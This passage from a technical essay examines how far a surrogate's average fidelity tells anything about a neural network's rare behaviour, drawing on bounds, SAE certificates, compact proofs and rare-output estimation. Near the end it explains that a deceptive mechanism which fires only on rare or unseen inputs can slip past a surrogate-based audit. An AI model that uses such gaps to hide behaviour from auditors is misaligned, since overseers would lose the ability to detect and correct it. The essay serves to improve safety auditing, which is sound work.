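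To test the equation under shift, they removed the 20% of halos in the densest surroundings and trained the network on the rest. The formula they extracted had the same form as one from a network trained on all the halos. Its average error was larger than the network's on familiar halos but much smaller on the dense ones:

| | Error on training halos | Error on dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
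| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

After extracting the formula, Cranmer and colleagues adjusted its constants to fit the training halos directly, so some of this success comes from the data rather than from imitating the network.

The reported errors measure how far each prediction is from the simulation, so they give only a range for the disagreement between the formula and the network. On dense halos, the two predictions must differ by at least 0.142 − 0.0892, or about 0.053, on average. On training halos, the average difference is between about 0.018, the difference between the two errors, and about 0.145, their sum. The formula and the network therefore disagree on dense halos, but we can't tell from these figures whether they disagree more there than on training halos.

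The formula is the better choice for an astronomer who wants to predict the density of matter, and its disagreement with the network is an advantage. But it is misleading for someone who wants to know how the network will behave, because it suggests that the network will handle dense halos well. The surrogate with one-hot attention caused the same problem on deeply nested brackets.

When a surrogate disagrees with its network because the surrogate is right, subtracting retraining disagreement may not remove that difference. Cranmer and colleagues don't report how retrained copies of their network compare on dense halos. If the copies all made similar errors there, as the BERT copies did on passive sentences, they would disagree little with each other, and the subtraction would leave most of the formula's disagreement with the network.

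## What does a high average-fidelity figure establish about the cases that matter?

A high average fidelity limits how often a network and its surrogate can disagree on common inputs. It guarantees little about rare inputs and nothing about inputs that the reference distribution D never produces. Three calculations show the extent of the guarantee. In each, F is the average fidelity on D, which we assume for now is exact.

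### Three bounds

Let T be a group of inputs, such as photographs taken in snow, that makes up a share P(T) of D. The disagreements in T are only some of all the disagreements, so P(T) times the disagreement rate in T is at most 1 − F. Dividing by P(T) gives:

Disagreement in T ≤ (1 − F) / P(T)

If a surrogate's average fidelity F is 99%, it disagrees with the network on 1% of inputs. A group that makes up 5% of inputs can therefore have a disagreement rate of at most 20%. In a group that makes up 0.1% of inputs, the surrogate could disagree with the network on every input. A fidelity score limits disagreement only in groups whose share of inputs is larger than 1 − F. Guaranteeing a disagreement rate of 1% or less in the smaller group would take a fidelity of at least 99.999%.

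The second bound concerns distribution shift. Let Q be the new distribution, and let w be the largest factor by which any input becomes more common. No disagreement can become more than w times as common, so:

Disagreement under Q ≤ w × (1 − F)

If no input becomes more than five times as common, a fidelity of 99% on D guarantees at least 95% on Q. Larger shifts quickly make the bound useless. In the road-sign example, snowy photographs went from 1% of inputs to 30%, so w is 30, and a fidelity of 98% guarantees only that disagreement is at most 60%, whereas the actual rate was 7.3%.

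Someone who knows how common each input is under Q can calculate a tighter worst case by assuming that the disagreements fall on the inputs whose frequency rises most from D to Q. In the example, the disagreements would cover every snowy photograph and enough others to make up 2% of D, which comes to 30.7% of the photographs in the colder country. If Q contains inputs that D never produces, w is infinite and there is no bound.

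The third bound is about how often the network gives a particular output. Let B be a set of outputs, such as dangerous commands. The two models can differ on whether an output is in B only when their outputs differ, so:

| Pr[f(x) in B] − Pr[g(x) in B] | ≤ 1 − F

A high average-fidelity figure is useful for estimating how often a network gives common outputs, but less useful for rare ones. If a surrogate with 99% fidelity approves 40% of loan applications, the network approves between 39% and 41%. But suppose a system handles a million requests a day, and a surrogate with 99.9% fidelity gives a dangerous command on one of them. The network could give as many as about 1,000 dangerous commands a day.

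Farooq and Iqbal's drone controllers have the same problem. Their decision trees matched the networks on 97.9% of actions, so the probability of a single bad action could differ between tree and network by up to 2.1 percentage points. That is seven times the verified collision probability, and a collision depends on many actions in a row. Their simulations of the original networks are much better evidence about collisions than the fidelity score.

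### If disagreements fell evenly

These bounds describe the worst case. The same scores would establish far more if disagreements fell evenly across all kinds of input:

| Question | Fidelity on D | Worst case | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement in a group with 5% of inputs | 99% | 20% | 1% |
| Disagreement in a group with 0.1% of inputs | 99% | 100% | 1% |
| Disagreement after some inputs become five times as common | 99% | 5% | 1% |
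| Network's rate for an output that the surrogate gives once in a million inputs | 99.9% | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |

In the last row, an even spread of disagreement means the surrogate matches the network on 99.9% of the inputs where the network gives the dangerous command. The surrogate therefore gives that command at least 99.9% as often as the network does, so the network's rate is at most 1.001 in a million.

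Anyone who applies an average score to a rare case assumes something like the last column. There is a specific reason to doubt that assumption, which is that a surrogate fitted to an average loses accuracy on rare behaviour first.

These bounds limit the total probability of the disagreements, but they don't limit what a search can find, and an attacker needs only one disagreement. Spreading the disagreements evenly would not help. If the models disagreed on one in 1,000 inputs of every kind, an attacker who could run both would need about 1,000 random tries to find a disagreement of the kind they wanted. The network that accepted "aca11" showed that a perfect score on a test set doesn't protect against such a search either.

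### The cost of testing a rare group

In practice, F is an estimate from a sample. Suppose a tester draws n inputs at random and finds no disagreements. If the true disagreement rate were ε, the probability of this result would be (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below 5% once ε exceeds about 3/n. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 3/n. With 300 inputs, the upper bound is 1%.

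To establish the same 1% bound for a group that makes up 0.1% of D, the tester needs 300 inputs from that group. Unless the tester can sample the group directly, getting them would take about 300,000 random draws from D. Among Farooq and Iqbal's 20,000 held-out pairs, a situation that occurs 0.1% of the time would appear about 20 times. Even if the tree matched the network every time, the true disagreement rate in that situation could be as high as 14%.

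These are the smallest samples that could work. If the tester finds one disagreement, the 1% bound requires about 474 inputs from the group instead of 300. Testing many groups also raises the chance that at least one bound is wrong. To be 95% confident in all the bounds for 1,000 groups, the tester needs about 990 inputs from each, with no disagreements.

Measuring fidelity on a particular group of inputs doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because fidelity only compares the surrogate's outputs with the network's. The hard part is thinking of the group and finding or generating examples of it. Fidelity scores for separate groups are much more informative than a single average, and users can reweight them when the mix of inputs changes. But each score is still an average over its group, so disagreement on a rare kind of case within the group can go unnoticed.

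### High percentiles

When disagreement is a matter of degree, a tester can report a high percentile as well as the mean. If the 99th percentile of the KL divergence is 2, 99% of inputs have a divergence of 2 or less. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested circuits this way and proved how large a sample is needed to estimate the percentile.

Suppose that we want an upper bound on the true p-th percentile, with p written as a fraction. We draw n independent inputs, sort their divergences and take a value slightly higher up the list, at position (p + ε) × n, rounded up. Call this position k. The value at position k is too low only if at least k of the draws fall below the true percentile. Each draw does so with probability p, so the binomial distribution gives:

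Probability that the bound holds = Pr[at most k − 1 successes in n trials with success probability p]

The result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution of divergences. The researchers calculated how many draws several bounds require:

| True percentile | Sample percentile used as the bound | Confidence | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 99th | 95% | 59 |
| 95th | 96th | 95% | 1,282 |
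| 99th | 99.5th | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99th | 99.5th | 99% | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 99.95th | 99.9% | 31,236 |

In the first row, the sample's 99th percentile is the largest of the 59 values. This is the 3/n rule again, since 3/59 is about 5%. The second row uses a value closer to the true percentile, which makes the bound less cautious but requires many more draws.

The theorem requires independent draws, but the million mixed pairs in the circuit tests were not independent. In the docstring task, for example, seven of the ten worst pairs share the same second input. The researchers suggest treating the million pairs as only 1,000 independent draws, which gives about 93% confidence in the bound on the 99th percentile.

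A percentile also does not limit how large the disagreement can be in the cases above it. If a group makes up 0.1% of inputs, all of it can lie above the 99.9th percentile. A bound on the 99.99th percentile would cover at least 90% of the group, but establishing it would take about 30,000 independent draws, even with the largest sampled disagreement as the bound.

### Checking each input

A user can decide input by input whether to rely on the surrogate, instead of making one claim about all inputs. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a check of this kind for SAEs on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with the names of possible classes. Their method, called steering, amplifies the SAE features that are active on an image and adds the resulting change to CLIP's activations, which often improves accuracy.

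Steering can do harm when the SAE describes an image badly, so they calculated the share of variance that the SAE fails to explain:

Unexplained variance = (squared reconstruction error) / (squared distance of the activations from their average)

If this exceeds a threshold, the system ignores the SAE and uses the original CLIP activations. The researchers set the threshold without labels, using errors on training images from two of the three collections on which they had trained the SAE. In the results below, 99% of those training images fell under the threshold:

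| Test images | Accuracy without steering | Steering every image | Steering with the check | Share of images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 61.07% | 64.63% | 64.63% | 100% |
| Aircraft | 24.87% | 18.57% | 24.87% | 0.09% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 51.79% | 45.78% | 51.92% | 6.97% |
| Food (Food101) | 80.72% | 81.06% | 80.70% | 0.89% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 31.61% | 30.76% | 31.57% | 85.52% |

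The SAE's training data included CIFAR-100 but none of the other four collections. The check rejected nearly every image of aircraft, scenes and food. This prevented a loss of about six points on aircraft and scenes, but steering would have helped slightly on food.

Reconstruction error was an unreliable guide to which satellite images to steer. When a stricter threshold limited steering to the 54% of images that the SAE rebuilt best, accuracy fell to 30.39%, lower than when the system steered every image. A small reconstruction error can still change the model's answer if it points in a direction to which the model is sensitive.

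Chatzoudis and colleagues measured accuracy, not agreement, so their results don't show how well the check would predict disagreement between a network and its surrogate. A user who is running the network anyway could detect disagreement by comparing the two outputs directly. With an SAE, this means running the later layers again on the reconstructed activations. With either check, the user can report how often the models agree on the inputs that pass and what share of inputs pass.

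### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a mathematically guaranteed bound on a language model's average loss from a surrogate, which they make by replacing the model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. The loss measures next-token prediction error in bits, and they calculate it after mixing the model's predictions equally with uniform guessing so that it can't become infinite.

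They first run the SAE on one set of text and record every feature that it uses. The surrogate may use only these features. On separate text, they then measure the terms of the bound:

Network's average loss ≤ surrogate's loss + average loss gap + Δ × missing-feature rate + sampling margin

The loss gap is the absolute difference between the original model's loss and its loss when running on the full SAE reconstruction. The missing-feature rate is the share of samples on which the SAE would have used a feature outside the recorded set, and Δ is the most the loss could change on such a sample. The guarantee holds with 95% probability if the test samples are independent draws from D and the researchers fixed the model, the SAE and the set of features beforehand.

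Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below the loss from uniform guessing, which is 16.97 bits. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 samples, the certificate is about 7.92 bits, so it is informative by this standard. But the surrogate and the original model had the same most likely next token only 67% of the time at that layer. At layer 20, they agreed only 36% of the time, yet a stricter version of the certificate still became informative with 450,000 samples.

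The certificate bounds an average loss and doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular input. A direct bound on the original model's loss is tighter, at 5.50 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether the SAE preserves enough information to support a bound at all. The low agreement may be partly due to their test settings, which allowed 64 active features instead of the 192 this SAE normally uses.

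One experiment shows how little an average can reveal about rare features. Removing every feature that had appeared fewer than 20 times in 2.24 million tokens raised the missing-feature rate from 0.3% to 40.7%, because many samples contain at least one rare feature. Yet the surrogate's average loss rose only from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits. The average doesn't show whether the removed features mattered little or mattered a lot on a few samples. The certificate uses the worst case for every affected sample, so it rose to 14.78 bits.

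The guarantee also doesn't carry over to other distributions. When the researchers replaced 15% of the tokens at random and measured the terms again, the certificate was still informative, but it was not informative on completely random tokens.

### Proofs about the network itself

A surrogate can also guide a proof about the network, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on the surrogate's fidelity. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They found that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most.

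This explanation is a simplification, and it is weakest when all four numbers are about 7 or lower, because the part of the network that copies numbers works as described only for larger ones. Such inputs make up only about 0.01% of the total, so failures there would barely change average fidelity.

Where the explanation leaves out part of the network's computation, the proofs assume that part takes the worst possible values for getting the right output. They count an input as correct only if the network would still output the right number, so they may count an input as wrong even when the network gets it right. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

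Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks and compared proofs that relied on the explanation to different degrees:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, on average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Use the network's structure to check fewer sequences | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Rely on more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

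The second proof uses the fact that, in these networks, correct answers on certain simpler sequences guarantee a correct answer on a more complicated one. It needs about four million times less computation than running every input, but its guarantee is 4.6 percentage points lower. The third needs even less computation but gives a much weaker guarantee.

A guaranteed accuracy of 95.31% is still an average, and the remaining 4.69% could include every member of a small group. But these proofs establish correctness for specific sets of inputs, so a user can check whether they cover the group that matters, which isn't possible with a fidelity score from a random sample.

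*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, since a more faithful one should give a tighter bound. The main obstacle is that worst-case errors accumulate. In a network with one layer and one attention head, Gross and colleagues approximated each of four matrices separately and found that the worst-case error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, making the guarantee worthless. They suggest that larger networks may require assumptions about how errors typically combine, which would give an estimate instead of a proof.

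### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton tested estimates of this kind for rare outputs. If an output occurs once in 10 billion inputs, a sample of 65,536 inputs will almost certainly contain no examples of it, just as it would if the output occurred once in 10²⁰ inputs.

The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python. Running each network about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text showed how often particular tokens were its top choice. The tokens selected for the test had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each estimation method had only 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities.

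Their first approach, importance sampling, makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a token is the top choice on one input in a million. If we sample from a distribution that makes those inputs 10,000 times as common, about 1% of the samples will produce the token. Counting each of those samples as 1/10,000 of an example gives the right average. In general, if p(x) is an input's original probability and q(x) is its new one, each example counts as p(x)/q(x).

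Searching the network itself for inputs that produce a given output avoids errors from a surrogate. But if the search finds no such inputs, the estimate is zero, no matter how dangerous the inputs it missed are.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. One version splits each of the network's final activation vectors into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and the method counts how many would produce the token. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, although the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated. Its accuracy in the tail therefore depends on an assumption that can't be fully tested with the ordinary samples.

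Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising, because training a network to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, which helps only with failures that the search can find.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) presents a method that estimates the probability of a rare output token in stages. The method fits a distribution to the network's activations and draws samples from it. It keeps the samples that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the selection with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the samples pass at each of six stages, the estimated probability is one in a million. The estimate's accuracy depends on the fitted distribution, which may be wrong in the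 tail.

Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with this loss:

Loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. The recombination method tends to overestimate rare probabilities, so it can beat the staged method under a score like this. When Parulekar and Liu penalised both kinds of error about equally, the staged method won for the one-layer and four-layer networks and nearly tied for the two-layer one. For a safety audit, an overestimate may be better than an underestimate.

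These methods produce estimates in a range where a fidelity score gives almost no information. But researchers have checked them only on small networks and random text, where they can find the true answer by running the network billions of times. Nobody could run that check for the rarest outputs of a large model.

### Does a clean surrogate clear the network?

Suppose that researchers build a readable surrogate of a language model, search it for a mechanism that produces deception, and find none. Barez and colleagues argue that this would not mean the original model has passed the test, because two models can give the same outputs through different computations. The researchers can conclude only that they did not find such a mechanism in the surrogate.

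High average fidelity is weak evidence that a surrogate includes a mechanism that rarely affects the network's output. If the mechanism affects the output on one input in 10,000, leaving it out lowers fidelity by at most 0.01 percentage points. If only inputs outside D, the distribution used to measure fidelity, trigger the mechanism, leaving it out doesn't lower fidelity at all.

A clean result can still be evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the surrogate is to keep the mechanism and how likely the search is to find it there. Suppose that we start with a 10% probability that the network has a deceptive mechanism, that the search finds 80% of those present in a surrogate, and that it never raises a false alarm:

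| Chance that the surrogate keeps the mechanism | Probability that the network has it after a clean search |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 9.3% |

In the second case, we learn almost nothing from the search. We can't tell which case we are in from a fidelity score, because it measures agreement on outputs, not whether a particular mechanism survived.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they searched. For example, a researcher could report finding no deception circuit among the 10% of components and connections with the highest attribution scores, which estimate each part's influence on the output. They also recommend combining such a search with behavioural tests, adversarial tests and, where possible, formal proofs.

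Even a careful explanation of the network itself can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers explained how small networks learn a family of mathematical operations. A second group argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third group then found gaps in both.

Many questions about a network concern its common behaviour, and a surrogate with 99% fidelity can still answer some of them well. It is guaranteed to match the network on at least 98% of any group that makes up half of the inputs, and to produce each output with a frequency within one percentage point of the network's.

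Surrogates are also a good source of hypotheses. If researchers find a suspicious mechanism in one, it may be an artefact of the simplification, but they can test for it in the network, for example with an interchange intervention. They run the network on two inputs, copy an internal value from one run into the other and check whether the output changes as the surrogate predicts. If they find nothing suspicious in the surrogate, they have no particular mechanism to test this way.

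A surrogate doesn't need high fidelity to be useful for finding a network's errors. Weiss and colleagues extracted a poor automaton from the email network, but their search still exposed errors in the network.
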